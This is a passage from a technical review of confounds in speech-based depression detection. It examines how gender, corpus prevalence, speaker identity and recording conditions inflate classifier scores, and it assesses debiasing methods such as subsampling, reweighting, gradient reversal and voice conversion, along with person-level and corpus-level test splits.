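Before balancing, all six networks flagged women more than three times as often as men. This strongly suggests that they used gender, or something in the voice that correlates with it, and the raw-audio networks did so about as much as the others. After balancing, the raw-audio networks flagged men more often than women.

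The bias affected depressed men most. The first spectrogram network identified nearly six of the seven depressed women but only about one of the five depressed men. It also wrongly flagged almost half of the healthy women as depressed. *A systematic review on automated clinical depression diagnosis* also reports lower scores for men, which it attributes to the small number of depressed men in training data.

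It is less clear that gender inflated the networks' overall scores. Flagging every woman in the development set as depressed gives a macro-F1 of only 0.51, so gender can't account for much of the spectrogram network's 0.627. Something else must explain most of the drop in score after balancing.

The fall from 0.627 to 0.539 after balancing could be due to chance, since it corresponds to roughly two more errors among 35 people. Loss of data seems a weaker explanation. The balanced set has 56 recordings and the official training set has 107, but DepAudioNet's original procedure already discards healthy speakers at random until they match the 31 depressed ones, which leaves about 62 recordings. Balancing therefore removed only about six more.

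Hu and colleagues repeated the balancing with two other networks, trained on the training and development interviews together and tested on the official test set. The networks received each speaker's gender as an input, so the experiment can't show whether a network would infer gender from the voice. Before balancing, the networks flagged women as depressed 2.6 and 1.9 times as often as men, although women and men in the test set were almost equally likely to be depressed. Balancing reduced the ratios to 0.96 and 0.84.

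Balancing the training set also lowered the two networks' F1 scores, from 0.626 to 0.593 and from 0.776 to 0.726. Losing a useful gender cue can't explain these drops, because gender doesn't predict depression in the test set. The loss of data is a better explanation, since balancing cut the training set from 142 people to 76. But the drops are small, as the networks made only one and two more errors among 47 people.

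Balancing gender by subsampling shows clearly who gets flagged, but it is a poor way to measure how much gender inflated a score. A better comparison would train on another set of the same size, with the same number of depressed people, that keeps the original gender difference.

Other methods keep all the data. *U-Fair* (Cheong, Bangar and colleagues, 2025) weights the training errors separately by gender, while Hu and colleagues subtract an estimate of gender's direct effect from the prediction.

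Some teams have trained one model on the women in DAIC-WOZ and another on the men, and reported better results. This is reasonable because depression may affect women's and men's speech differently. But each model also learns how common depression is among the speakers it was trained on, so a system that combines their results uses gender as a cue.

### Real differences and accidents of recruitment

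A gender difference in a dataset may reflect the population or only the way researchers found their participants. *Depression Prevalence in Adolescents and Adults* (Brody and Hughes, 2025) reports that in a US survey of people aged 12 and over, 16.0% of females and 10.1% of males scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9, which has one more question than the PHQ-8. If half the population is female, predicting those scores from gender alone gives an AUC of 0.56.

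That matches the figure for all 189 people in DAIC-WOZ, so the full dataset doesn't exaggerate how informative gender is. The match may be a coincidence, since the project didn't recruit by random sampling. The larger difference in the training set could easily have arisen by chance when the organisers divided the interviews. Yang and colleagues found even this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.066).

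When depression rates differ between women and men in the population, not just in the dataset, a detector that uses gender will make somewhat better predictions on average. Doctors also consider how common an illness is among people like the patient. But the clinic already knows the patient's gender and doesn't need speech software to infer it. Researchers should report the AUC separately for women and for men to show how much the software adds. Everyone in each group has the same gender, so gender alone would give an AUC of exactly 0.5.

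How much weight a detector should give to a real gender difference in depression also depends on who uses it. Brody and Hughes report depression in 26.5% of girls and 12.2% of boys aged 12 to 19, so predicting depression from gender alone gives an AUC of 0.61. At ages 20 to 39, the rates are 19.0% for women and 14.3% for men, which is not a significant difference, and the AUC is 0.54. A detector that had learned the teenage difference would flag too many women in their thirties relative to men.

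A difference that comes from recruitment has no such justification. If a team recruits depressed patients from a postnatal clinic and healthy volunteers from an engineering department, nearly all the patients will be women and most of the volunteers will be men. Gender will then predict the label far better than it does elsewhere. A detector trained on this data will perform worse on ordinary patients and will miss depressed men. The team should recruit comparable groups, or at least balance the data before training.

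### Merging corpora

Depression datasets are small, so researchers often merge several. Polak and colleagues studied five collections with 590 speakers in total. Two of the collections, MPDD-Elderly and MPDD-Young, come from a 2025 competition on depression detection in Mandarin.

| Corpus | Language | People | Depressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANDROIDS, reading task | Italian | 112 | 58 (52%) |
| DAIC-WOZ | English | 141 | 41 (29%) |
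| EATD | Mandarin | 162 | 30 (19%) |
| MPDD-Elderly | Mandarin | 87 | 11 (13%) |
| MPDD-Young | Mandarin | 88 | 10 (11%) |

A program given only each person's source corpus has an AUC of 0.697 on this collection, considerably higher than the AUC from gender alone in DAIC-WOZ. It is higher because prevalence differs more between these corpora than between genders in DAIC-WOZ, and because 81% of the possible pairs compare people from different corpora. If one corpus contained only patients and another only healthy people, as in the two studies that Alghowinem and colleagues criticised, the AUC would be 1.

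The careful matching within ANDROIDS does not prevent a classifier from using the source corpus as a cue, because ANDROIDS has a far larger share of depressed people than the other corpora.

A classifier can exploit these differences only if it can distinguish the corpora, which Polak and colleagues found to be easy even after scaling all the recordings to the same loudness. They represented each speaker in six ways, using the eGeMAPS measurements and embeddings from five pretrained speech networks. A linear classifier trained on these representations identified the right corpus for 97.5% to 99.8% of speakers, while always choosing the largest corpus would be right for 27.5%.

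Language must make some of the corpora easy to tell apart, since English and Italian each occur in only one. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the classifier also separated the three Mandarin corpora, which differ in speaker age, task and probably recording conditions.

Polak and colleagues then trained classifiers to detect depression and tested them in two ways. In pooled cross-validation, every corpus supplied both training and test speakers, but no speaker appeared in both. In leave-one-corpus-out testing, they trained on four corpora and tested on the fifth. These are the AUCs:

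| Representation | Leave-one-corpus-out | Pooled | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLS-R | 0.434 | 0.725 | 0.291 |
| mHuBERT-147 | 0.461 | 0.681 | 0.220 |
| WavLM-Base+ | 0.472 | 0.680 | 0.209 |
| WavLM-Base | 0.467 | 0.675 | 0.208 |
| HuBERT | 0.456 | 0.665 | 0.208 |
| eGeMAPS | 0.475 | 0.629 | 0.154 |

None of the classifiers did better than chance on a new corpus. Even in the pooled test, five of the six scored below 0.697, the AUC obtained from corpus membership alone. Polak and colleagues warn against subtracting 0.697 from a model's score, because a model may use the corpus cue only partly and combine it with real signs of depression. Still, a pooled AUC of 0.68 is not evidence that a classifier has detected any of those signs.

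The gap between the two tests could have causes other than the classifiers' reliance on prevalence. The classifiers might have learned signs of depression that occur only in certain languages or tasks, which would help in the pooled test and fail on a new corpus. The two tests also weighted the training data differently.

### Shuffling labels within each corpus

Polak and colleagues isolated the effect of prevalence by shuffling the labels among the speakers within each corpus. ANDROIDS, for example, still had 58 people labelled "depressed", but they were now chosen at random. A classifier could no longer detect depression, but it could still learn that Italian speakers were more likely to have the label. Chaibub Neto and colleagues instead shuffled labels across everyone, which also removed differences between groups.

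The researchers did this 200 times for three collections of increasing size, using four of the speech networks. The last column gives the pooled test's average advantage over leave-one-corpus-out testing after shuffling.

| Corpora | People | Corpus-only AUC | Remaining advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mandarin | 337 | 0.567 | 0.003 |
| Three Mandarin and DAIC-WOZ | 478 | 0.621 | 0.023 |
| All five | 590 | 0.697 | 0.060 |

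The advantage grew as corpus membership became more informative, as expected if the classifiers were using it. The ordering is consistent, but three overlapping collections are too few to measure the relationship. The effect was also fairly small, since an advantage of 0.060 is less than a third of the gap that any speech network showed with the real labels.

### Making the prevalences equal

Another experiment suggests a larger effect. Polak and colleagues removed people from the corpora until about 19% of the speakers in each were depressed, which lowered the corpus-only AUC to 0.501. This also made the dataset smaller, so they ran a control that removed about as many people but kept the original prevalences. They also tried keeping everyone but changing how much each person counted in training. The last two columns show the pooled AUC minus the leave-one-corpus-out AUC.

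| Data | People | Corpus-only AUC | eGeMAPS | WavLM-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 590 | 0.697 | 0.113 | 0.206 |
| Smaller sample, original prevalences | 455 | 0.697 | 0.102 | 0.209 |
| Smaller sample, equal prevalences | 454 | 0.501 | −0.032 | 0.023 |
| Everyone, reweighted in training | 590 | 0.697 | 0.052 | 0.194 |

Equalising the prevalences nearly closed the gap, while shrinking the dataset hardly changed it. The eGeMAPS gap starts at 0.113 rather than 0.154 because this was a separate analysis. The confidence intervals are wide (−0.067 to 0.115 for WavLM-Base), so a moderate gap could remain.

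The size-matched control is a good idea, but it has about 116 depressed people, while the equalised sample, at a prevalence of 19%, has about 86. Most of the people lost came from ANDROIDS, which kept only about 13 of its 58 depressed speakers. Those 58 had a psychiatrist's diagnosis, and their illness may have been easier to detect than that of people who scored just above a questionnaire cutoff. If so, removing most of them would lower the pooled AUC even if no classifier had used the corpus cue. This may partly explain why equalisation had a much larger effect than the shuffling test would suggest.

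Reweighting gives all the corpora the same effective prevalence in training without discarding any speakers. Each depressed speaker in a corpus with prevalence p gets the weight p*/p, where p* is the target prevalence, and each healthy speaker gets (1 − p*) / (1 − p). With a target of 19%, a depressed speaker in ANDROIDS would get a weight of 0.37 and a healthy one 1.69.

Reweighting halved the gap for eGeMAPS but barely changed it for WavLM-Base. One possible explanation is that WavLM-Base supplies 768 numbers per speaker, more than there are speakers. A linear classifier with that many inputs can fit nearly all the training labels however they are weighted, so reweighting has little effect. Another is that something other than prevalence caused much of the WavLM-Base gap. Polak and colleagues conclude that reweighting is not a general remedy, and they don't recommend discarding data either.

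Researchers can remove the corpus cue from a pooled test without retraining the classifier. They can calculate the AUC within each corpus and average the results, so that they compare depressed Italians only with healthy Italians. Knowing the corpus then can't raise the score, just as knowing gender can't when women and men are scored separately. Polak and colleagues don't report this average, which would show how much of the pooled 0.68 remains without the corpus cue. This method would not remove cues within a corpus, such as a microphone used mostly for its patients.

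### Country and ethnicity

Corpora differ in so many ways that even a large contrast between two of them is hard to explain. In *Multimodal Gender Fairness in Depression Prediction*, Cameron, Cheong and colleagues (2024) trained the same kinds of model separately on the American E-DAIC and the Chinese CMDC. A small neural network using only audio was 93% accurate on CMDC and 69% on E-DAIC. The standard acoustic measurements differed significantly between depressed and healthy speakers in CMDC but not in E-DAIC.

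Depression might be more audible in Chinese speakers, but everyone in CMDC also answered the same 12 questions in a clinically approved interview, while Ellie's conversations varied. Cameron and colleagues say they can't tell which difference is responsible. They propose recording people in several countries with one protocol, which would help separate the two.

Ethnicity could act as a cue even within a single country. Yang and colleagues looked for this in recordings of talks by 30 native English speakers, who also rated their own anxiety. Hispanic and African American speakers had higher jitter, a measure of irregularity in the voice's pitch, than White speakers of the same gender. The groups also reported different levels of anxiety, so a model could have used ethnicity as a shortcut. But a simple model that estimated anxiety from four voice measurements did not reproduce the differences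 between groups, which suggests it hadn't learned the shortcut. The sample was very small, with only two Hispanic women.

For depression, the closest evidence comes from transcripts. In *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection*, Junias, Kini and Chaspari (2025) fine-tuned a language model on DAIC-WOZ. Among depressed participants, the model identified 71% of those who were White, 46% of those who were African American and none of those who were Hispanic. A model would produce this result if it had learned to associate Hispanic speakers with the label "not depressed". But only three Hispanic participants were depressed, and a model that finds half of all depressed people would miss all three by chance about one time in eight.

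## Removing a confound from the data or the model

Besides balancing and reweighting, researchers can deal with a confound earlier, when they recruit and record people, or later, while the model trains or when it makes a prediction. Acting early costs the most, but recruiting and recording both groups the same way also removes differences that nobody thought to measure.

### Matching patients and controls

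In ANDROIDS, patients and healthy people were recruited to match in age, gender and education, so a classifier gains little from recognising these traits. But matching could not keep the interviewers from treating the two groups differently.

A stricter design would use one room and one microphone, keep the interviewer unaware of the diagnosis, and record patients and controls in mixed order. If the microphone then broke halfway through the study, its replacement would affect both groups.

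Researchers can also match people after collecting the data, as Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues did in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening over simple symptoms checkers* (2024). They gathered recordings from 67,842 people in the UK, 23,514 of whom had tested positive for COVID-19. Their classifier separated infected from uninfected people with an AUC of 0.846. But the infected people were much more likely to have symptoms, partly because of how the study had recruited them. When the researchers matched the two groups on symptoms and other measured characteristics, the AUC fell to 0.619. Predictions based on reported symptoms were better than those based on voices.

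Unlike the original figure, the matched figure measures only how well a detector can identify infection among people who report the same symptoms. Infection causes symptoms, so matching on them removes some of the signal a detector could legitimately use. Depression researchers face the same choice. Matching on age, site or microphone is safe, but matching on sleep problems or speaking rate would remove some of the evidence of the illness.

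Matching also discards speakers. Polak and colleagues, for example, dropped 136 of their 590 speakers to equalise prevalence across five merged corpora. If data are scarce, researchers can match the test set alone. The classifier may still have learned the confound from the training data, but this will no longer raise its score.

### Gradient reversal

Most remedies inside the model use adversarial training. The network turns a recording into features, the numbers on which it bases its answer, and two classifiers work from them. One predicts depression and the other identifies the speaker. Ravi and colleagues trained a network of this kind in 2022 to minimise the following quantity:

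```
total loss = depression loss − λ × speaker loss
```

A loss measures how wrong a classifier is. The total is the depression loss minus the speaker loss multiplied by a weight, λ, so it falls when the depression predictions improve and when the speaker predictions get worse.

If the speaker classifier is trained to maximise its own loss, it can do so by giving wrong answers while the features still reveal who is speaking. *Multimodal Domain Generalization for Depression Detection* (Tabaraei, Simonetta and Ntalampiras, 2026) avoids this by placing a gradient reversal layer between the features and the speaker classifier. The layer passes the features to the classifier unchanged. During training, it takes the classifier's gradient, which indicates how to change the weights to reduce the error, and multiplies it by −λ before passing it back. The classifier therefore keeps getting better at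 identifying speakers, while the part of the network that produces the features changes to make this harder.

Tabaraei and colleagues applied the method to audio and transcripts from the ANDROIDS interviews. Accuracy rose from 90.7% to 93.2%, or about three more people correctly classified out of 116, but the difference was not significant.

Ravi and colleagues tested their method on DAIC-WOZ and on CONVERGE, a collection of Mandarin interviews with women. From CONVERGE, they used 1,185 speakers for training and 507 for evaluation. They also compared how far apart different speakers' features were with how much each speaker's features varied.

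| Dataset and input | λ | Macro-F1 before | Macro-F1 after | Speaker separation before | Speaker separation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIC-WOZ, spectrogram | 0.000005 | 0.619 | 0.646 | 4.81 | 4.60 |
| DAIC-WOZ, raw audio | 0.000001 | 0.646 | 0.660 | 2.17 | 1.84 |
| DAIC-WOZ, wav2vec 2.0 | 0.001 | 0.686 | 0.692 | 1.56 | 1.52 |
| CONVERGE, spectrogram | 0.00005 | 0.879 | 0.890 | 42.66 | 40.61 |
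| CONVERGE, raw audio | 0.0002 | 0.829 | 0.857 | 302.3 | 74.64 |
| CONVERGE, XLSR | 0.0002 | 0.912 | 0.915 | 75.54 | 71.62 |

All six F1 scores rose, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because Ravi and colleagues tried several values of λ and kept the best, apparently judging them on the evaluation speakers. A tiny λ roughly reproduces the original network, so the best of several values will rarely score below that network.

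Speaker separation fell by three quarters for raw audio on CONVERGE, but by only 3% to 15% in the other five cases. The small values of λ may explain these smaller reductions. A classifier that guesses among 107 speakers has a loss of about 4.67, which a λ of 0.000005 reduces to about 0.00002. The loss for guessing between depressed and healthy is about 0.69, some 30,000 times larger. The weighted speaker loss is therefore almost negligible at the start of training, though it can grow because it has no upper limit.

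That missing limit can also make training unstable. *Enhancing accuracy and privacy in speech-based depression detection through speaker disentanglement* (Ravi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) therefore added three methods that train the speaker classifier to give every speaker the same probability. In early trials, the classifier quickly learned to output equal probabilities whatever the features contained, so the features kept their information about the speaker. To prevent this, the researchers added random noise to the target probabilities in one of the methods.

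They tried all four methods on nine combinations of input and network. F1 on the DAIC-WOZ development set rose in all 36 cases, and they report 22 of the gains as significant. One of those 22 came from a spectrogram network that, with adversarial training, classified 25 of the 35 interviews correctly instead of 24. A difference of one interview could not be significant in a test that treats each person as one sample, so they presumably counted segments as if they were independent.

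A majority vote of five networks gave the best F1, 0.80, up from 0.69 without speaker removal. When the researchers averaged the networks' scores instead, speaker removal raised F1 only from 0.579 to 0.580. On the official test set the system scored 0.55, where random guessing would score about 0.50. Another system's test-set score rose by 18%, but only from 0.43 to 0.51.

### Supplying the speaker's identity separately

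Zuo and Mak's network needs no competing speaker classifier because it receives the speaker's identity separately. An encoder compresses the 1,536 numbers that describe each answer into 256, and a decoder approximates the original numbers from those 256 and the speaker's identity. The depression classifier uses only the 256 numbers, so it can assess someone who wasn't in the training data.

Zuo and Mak added the parts one at a time and averaged the macro-F1 over 20 training runs:

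| Version | Development | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 0.710 | 0.500 |
| With compression | 0.787 | 0.560 |
| With compression and speaker identity | 0.805 | 0.601 |
| Depression error also trains the encoder | 0.662 | 0.480 |

Compression accounts for most of the gain on the development set and more than half of it on the test set. It limits how much detail of any kind the network can fit, so much of the improvement may have little to do with speakers in particular. The differences between versions are significant across the 20 runs, which shows that the result doesn't depend on the random starting weights. But every run used the same 47 test interviews, so the runs don't show whether the result would hold for other people.

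The last row is the most informative. It is the only version in which Zuo and Mak let the depression classifier's error reach the encoder. The features of different speakers became visibly easier to separate, and the score fell below that of the classifier alone. With so few people, training the encoder to predict depression evidently encouraged it to encode who was speaking.

### Removing gender

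The same adversarial method can be applied to any characteristic that researchers have recorded. In *Domain Adversarial Training for Mitigating Gender Bias in Speech-based Mental Health Detection*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) replaced the speaker classifier with one that predicts gender, and fine-tuned three pretrained speech networks on E-DAIC. Macro-F1 rose from 0.57 to 0.67 for wav2vec 2.0, from 0.55 to 0.68 for HuBERT and from 0.56 to 0.68 for WavLM.

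These would be impressive gains, but gender is a very strong cue in this test set. Depressed speakers account for 74% of the women's segments and only 19% of the men's. The published counts show what a program would score if it flagged every segment spoken by a woman:

```
depressed class:  F1 = 2 × 316 / (429 + 624)        = 0.60
healthy class:    F1 = 2 × 1,330 / (1,638 + 1,443)  = 0.86
macro-F1 = 0.73
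```

Predicting from gender alone therefore beats all three networks, with or without adversarial training. A network that stopped using gender should score lower on this test set, so the higher scores are not evidence that the method removed the bias. They could mean that the networks relied on gender more.

Scores within each gender avoid this problem. Averaged over women and men, they rose by only 3 to 5 points, compared with 10 to 13 points overall. But the overall and within-gender scores can't come from the same predictions, which makes it hard to say how much the method helped. An overall F1 score must lie between the scores for women and men, because it combines their counts. For HuBERT after adversarial training, the depressed-class F1 is 0.58 overall, 0.49 for women and 0.34 for men. WavLM's results are inconsistent in the same way.

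Hu and colleagues correct for gender only when the network produces its output. Their method, counterfactual inference, estimates what the network would output given only the person's gender and subtracts that from the actual output. A small network produces a score from gender alone, and a larger one produces a score from gender and sound together.

```
actual answer       = f(gender score + combined score)
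gender-only answer  = f(gender score + learned constant)
final answer        = actual answer − gender-only answer
```

The function f is the logarithm of the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant replaces the combined score when there is no recording to assess.

Hu and colleagues tested two networks on the 47 interviews in the official DAIC-WOZ test set. Seven of the 24 women and seven of the 23 men were depressed. The published ratios, accuracies and F1 scores are enough to calculate how many people each network flagged.

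| Network | Women flagged | Men flagged | Depressed people found |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, original | 11 | 4 | 7 of 14 |
| First, corrected | 6 | 8 | 7 of 14 |
| Second, original | 10 | 5 | 10 of 14 |
| Second, corrected | 7 | 9 | 11 of 14 |

The correction changed who got flagged, but it overshot, and both networks then flagged more men than women. The first network's F1 score rose from 0.626 to 0.644 because it raised one fewer false alarm, but it found no additional depressed people.

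The overshoot may come from f, which flattens as its input rises. Suppose that the score for "depressed" from gender alone is 0.5 for women and −0.5 for men, the constant is 0, and a woman and a man both get a combined score of 2. After the subtraction, the woman's score is 0.40 and the man's is 0.77, so the same evidence counts for almost twice as much in the man. The combined score also uses gender, so the subtraction could not remove all of gender's influence even if f were linear.

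### Removing the interviewer's influence

In *Mitigating Interviewer Bias in Multimodal Depression Detection*, Zhang and Poellabauer (2025) applied gradient reversal to the interviewer's questions to counter the bias those questions introduce. Their system uses sound and text from the whole dialogue. Tabaraei and colleagues list its F1 on ANDROIDS as 0.73, the lowest of the 12 trained systems for which they give an F1.

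A low score on ANDROIDS may be a good sign, because a system that does not use the interviewer's words loses a very effective shortcut. Those words alone were enough for a macro-F1 of 0.98 in experiments by Watawana and colleagues. But a weak model would also score poorly. Comparing the same system with and without gradient reversal would help separate the two explanations, as would replacing the interviewer's lines with those from another interview and checking whether the system's predictions change.

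### Changing the speech itself

Researchers can also change the audio instead of the network. Ravi and colleagues used voice-conversion software to give every DAIC-WOZ participant the same voice, then trained a standard detector on the result. Macro-F1 on the development set rose from 0.608 to 0.624, which they took as support for the idea that speaker features introduce bias. But both scores correspond to 13 errors among 35 participants. After conversion, the detector correctly identified two more depressed people and wrongly flagged two more healthy ones.

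Ravi and colleagues point out that voice conversion can also remove signs of depression along with the original voice. Traces of the original speaker may remain, because the software was trained on British people reading aloud, while DAIC-WOZ contains spontaneous American speech.

*DepFlow* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) generates new speech to break the link between depression and negative words. A language model classified the sentiment of 9,234 utterances from the DAIC-WOZ training set. It labelled 36.2% of depressed participants' utterances as negative, compared with 30.2% of healthy participants'. Li and colleagues call this a strong coupling, citing a chi-square of 38, but with so many utterances even a weak association produces a large chi-square. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1 and corrects for sample size, is only 0.06. Small differences could still add up over a long interview.

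DepFlow trains an encoder to represent how depressed a voice sounds, using gradient reversal to suppress information about the speaker's identity and the words. A speech generator then produces new sentences in a given person's voice, at a chosen level of depression. Li and colleagues use the generator to make depressed-sounding recordings of neutral or cheerful sentences, which they add to the training data to help detectors recognise people who hide their depression behind positive language.

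| Detector | Macro-F1, original data | Macro-F1, with DepFlow | Youden's J, original data | Youden's J, with DepFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DepAudioNet | 0.482 | 0.526 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| NUSD | 0.514 | 0.577 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| HAREN-CTC | 0.525 | 0.551 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

All three detectors improved, but they started at about the level of guessing and did not get far above it. Breaking the link with sentiment may not have caused the improvement. When Li and colleagues repeated the procedure with a different speech generator, all three detectors did worse than with no added speech. With DepAudioNet as the detector, an existing method that varies the time and frequency resolution of the input reached 0.518, nearly as high as DepFlow. A more direct test would compare how often a detector recognises depressed people from their cheerful utterances before and after training on the new speech.

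The generated speech can also spread a confound. The encoder learns what depression sounds like from the DAIC-WOZ labels, so if depressed participants' recordings had more background hum, it could treat hum as a sign of depression. The generator might then reproduce the hum in thousands of new recordings. DepFlow also made 194 utterances for each person with severe depression and only 13 for each person with few or no symptoms, so a few voices may dominate the new training set.

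### The limit on speaker invariance

Researchers call features "speaker-invariant" if nobody could identify the speaker from them. In a dataset with one label per person, perfectly speaker-invariant features would be useless for detecting depression.

The argument uses mutual information, written I(A;B), which is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. It is zero if they are independent. Let U be the speaker, Y the depression label and Z the features. Each speaker has one label, so anyone who knows U also knows Y. It follows that:

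```
I(Z;U) = I(Z;Y) + I(Z;U | Y)
```

The left side is the information the features contain about the speaker. On the right, the first term is their information about depression, and the second is any further information about the speaker once the label is known. Neither term can be negative, so the features can't contain more information about depression than about the speaker. If I(Z;U) is zero, I(Z;Y) must be zero too.

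However, a depression detector has to reveal only a little about who is speaking. Identifying one of the 107 DAIC-WOZ training speakers takes 6.7 bits, and the depression label supplies at most 0.87. If each speaker is equally likely, a random guess is right once in 107 times, and a random guess among the people who share the speaker's label is right twice in 107 times. A perfect depression detector therefore only needs to double the chance of identifying the speaker. After Yeh and colleagues' adversarial training, one network still identified the speaker of 67% of segments among 38 people, far above the 5% or so that doubling would give.

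A better target is to make I(Z;U | Y) zero, so that the features carry no information about the speaker beyond the diagnosis. They can then separate depressed from healthy people, but not people within either group. Adversarial training could pursue this by having the speaker classifier distinguish people only within each group.

Zuo, Mak and Tu, in *Promoting Independence of Depression and Speaker Features for Speaker Disentanglement*, tried a different addition. They extended Zuo and Mak's system with a term meant to make depression and speaker information independent, given the features:

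```
I(Y;U | Z) = H(Y | Z) − H(Y | U,Z)
```

H is the remaining uncertainty about the label. Zuo and colleagues note that each participant has only one recording, so the speaker's identity determines the label and the last term is zero. That leaves H(Y | Z), the uncertainty about depression given the features, which an ordinary depression classifier already trains to reduce. In principle, the new term therefore gives more weight to the usual objective and doesn't discourage the features from revealing the speaker. They estimate the term with an auxiliary network, so its effect in practice may differ somewhat. The reported gain on the development set, from 0.73 to 0.76, is equivalent to classifying about one more interview correctly.

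The equation for the limit also shows which confounds speaker removal can't eliminate. In the earlier example, patients were recorded on a hospital laptop and volunteers in a university studio. Features that encoded only "laptop" or "studio" would reveal nothing about the speaker beyond the label, so they would meet even the better target. A method that removed information about the microphone instead would face the original problem, because the microphone perfectly predicts the label. To separate the two, researchers need recordings of some patients in the studio or some volunteers on the laptop. Matching also requires such recordings, and no training method can substitute for them.

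### Recording people as their state changes

The limit disappears if researchers record the same people both when they are depressed and when they are well, because the speaker's identity then no longer determines the label. If each person contributes equal numbers of recordings in each state, identity gives no information about the label, and features could in principle identify depression perfectly without identifying anyone. If the share of recordings made while depressed varies from person to person, speaker and label remain partly linked.

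Such a design also holds constant whatever stays the same about a person, including gender, accent and usually their phone. *Zero-shot personalization of speech foundation models for depressed mood monitoring* (Gerczuk, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues, 2023) used recordings of 143 German speakers, about a third of whom had major depression. For two weeks, a phone app asked them three times a day to record themselves and rate their depressed mood from 0 to 10, which produced 5,660 sessions. The researchers tested models on people not in the training data.

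Some models also used personal data collected beforehand, such as age, medication and depression questionnaires. The table shows rank correlations between predicted and reported mood, first across all recordings and then within each person, averaged over people.

| Model | Across people | Within a person |
|---|---|---|
| Acoustic measurements | 0.161 | 0.132 |
| Acoustic measurements and personal data | 0.737 | 0.143 |
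| Fine-tuned wav2vec | 0.315 | 0.299 |
| Fine-tuned wav2vec adjusted by personal data | 0.709 | 0.373 |

The second row shows that a high correlation across people can be misleading. The model's predictions correlated with the mood ratings at 0.737 but hardly tracked changes in each person's mood. The model had mostly used the questionnaires to learn which people tended to feel worse. One questionnaire score, taken before the two weeks began, correlated with the mood ratings at 0.694 without any recordings.

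The best within-person correlation, 0.373, is modest but real evidence that speech changes with mood. Part of that correlation comes from what people said. Participants read three questions aloud, such as "How are you feeling right now?", and then answered them. The correlation was 0.435 for the answers and 0.192 for the readings, where everyone said the same words every time. Reading aloud also leaves less room for changes in pace and pauses, so the gap isn't due to words alone.

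A within-person design doesn't remove confounds that change with the person's state. People may feel worse in the evening, when their voices are tired and the television is on. Comparing only recordings from the same time of day would remove part of this confound. Two weeks of mood ratings are also not the same as an episode of depression and recovery, which would take months to record. During those months, a new medicine or phone could change the recordings.

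### Does a higher score mean that the confound is gone?

The meaning of a higher score after "debiasing" depends on whether the confound also predicts the label in the test data. Learning the traits of training speakers doesn't help a model classify new speakers, so removing speaker information can raise the score on a speaker-disjoint test. But so can anything else that reduces overfitting. One control would be to repeat the adversarial training with the speaker labels shuffled among the segments. If the score rose just as much, the removal of speaker information would not be the reason.

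If the confound predicts the label in the test data, as gender does in E-DAIC, removing it should usually lower the score, so a large rise needs another explanation.

To check more directly whether the confound remains, researchers can freeze the cleaned network, train a new classifier, or probe, to predict the confound from its features, and test the probe on held-out recordings. The speaker classifier from the adversarial training can't replace this probe, because its poor performance may only mean that it was too simple or that the features kept changing before it could adapt.

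Ravi and colleagues provide a good example, although they present it as a measure of privacy. They checked whether a person's new features still matched the same person's features from the original network. For WavLM, three of the four removal methods seemed to work well, scoring 73% to 84% on hiding identity, where 100% is ideal. But when they trained new speaker-comparison models on the cleaned features alone, voices were 22% to 44% more distinct than before. The network had changed how it represented each person without making people harder to tell apart. Even for the system with the F1 of 0.80, about 78% of the original distinctiveness remained.

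The encoder in Li and colleagues' system also retains some information about the speaker's identity. When they used its features to judge whether two recordings came from the same person, the error rate was 35.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. The encoder substantially reduces speaker information, but the paper is wrong to call the features "speaker-invariant".

A probe that fails to detect a confound may be too weak, so it is worth trying a small neural network as well as a linear classifier. Even if a probe succeeds, the depression classifier may not be using the information it detected. To find out, researchers need to change the confound and check whether the classifier's predictions change, as Amiri and Kodrasi did with background noise. For gender, they could shift the pitch and resonance of a recording towards those of the other sex and see whether the predicted probability of depression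 changes. Pitch can also carry signs of depression, so they would need to preserve its rise and fall.

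## Testing on new speakers and new corpora

The right data to hold out for testing depends on how the detector will be used. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, argue that the test data should differ from the training data in the same way that future patients will. The table lists the splits they recommend, except for the last row, which extends their reasoning to language.

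| Intended use | What to hold out | Can the patient's own recordings be in training? |
|---|---|---|
| Screening new patients | Whole people | No |
| Following a known patient | Each person's later recordings | Yes, but only earlier ones |
| Use at a new clinic | Whole clinics | No |
| Use in a new language | All data in that language | No |

In one example of a bad split, walking speed hardly separates two healthy people from two people with Parkinson's disease, so a classifier tested on a new person is right about half the time. When ten recordings per person are split at random between training and test sets, the classifier scores 100% because each person's speed identifies them.

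Saeb and colleagues also reviewed 62 papers that made clinical predictions from phones and wearable sensors. In 28 of them, the researchers split the data by recording instead of by person. Those papers reported a median error of 5.6%, compared with 13% for the others. The two groups of papers studied different problems, so the split may not explain the whole difference.

If the software will follow a patient over time, that patient's earlier recordings belong in the training data. A random split is still wrong, because the model could use a recording from June to infer the patient's state in March. Researchers should train on the earlier recordings and test on the later ones. They also need a baseline that repeats the patient's last known state. If nine patients in ten are in the same state at the next visit, that baseline is 90% accurate without any audio.

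### The objection to splitting by person

*Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) contains a debate between Saeb et al. and their reviewers, which *GigaScience* published with the paper. Max Little, one of the reviewers, argued that splitting by person can also mislead. Cross-validation assumes that the training and test data come from the same distribution. In a set of Parkinson's voice recordings, Little found that one measurement was distributed differently in each person than in everyone else, so holding out a whole person breaks this assumption.

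Little proposed a model of the data in which a random split is valid. Each recording is an independent draw from a mixture of people, and recordings from the same person are alike but don't otherwise depend on one another. The weakness of this model is that it implies future recordings will come from people already in the dataset. The mixture must be limited to those people, because hundreds of independent draws from the whole population would almost never return to the same 40. The random split therefore correctly estimates the error for a clinic that never sees new patients, but Saeb and colleagues were asking about a clinic that does see them.

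Little's argument about small samples is better supported. In an experiment by Saeb and colleagues on recognising activities such as walking and sitting from phone sensors, the error on new people was 27% with two people in the dataset and about 7% with 30. Much of the error with two people came from having too few people to learn from. But the random split gave an error of about 2% even with two people, so it was not a useful estimate of how the model would do on a new person.

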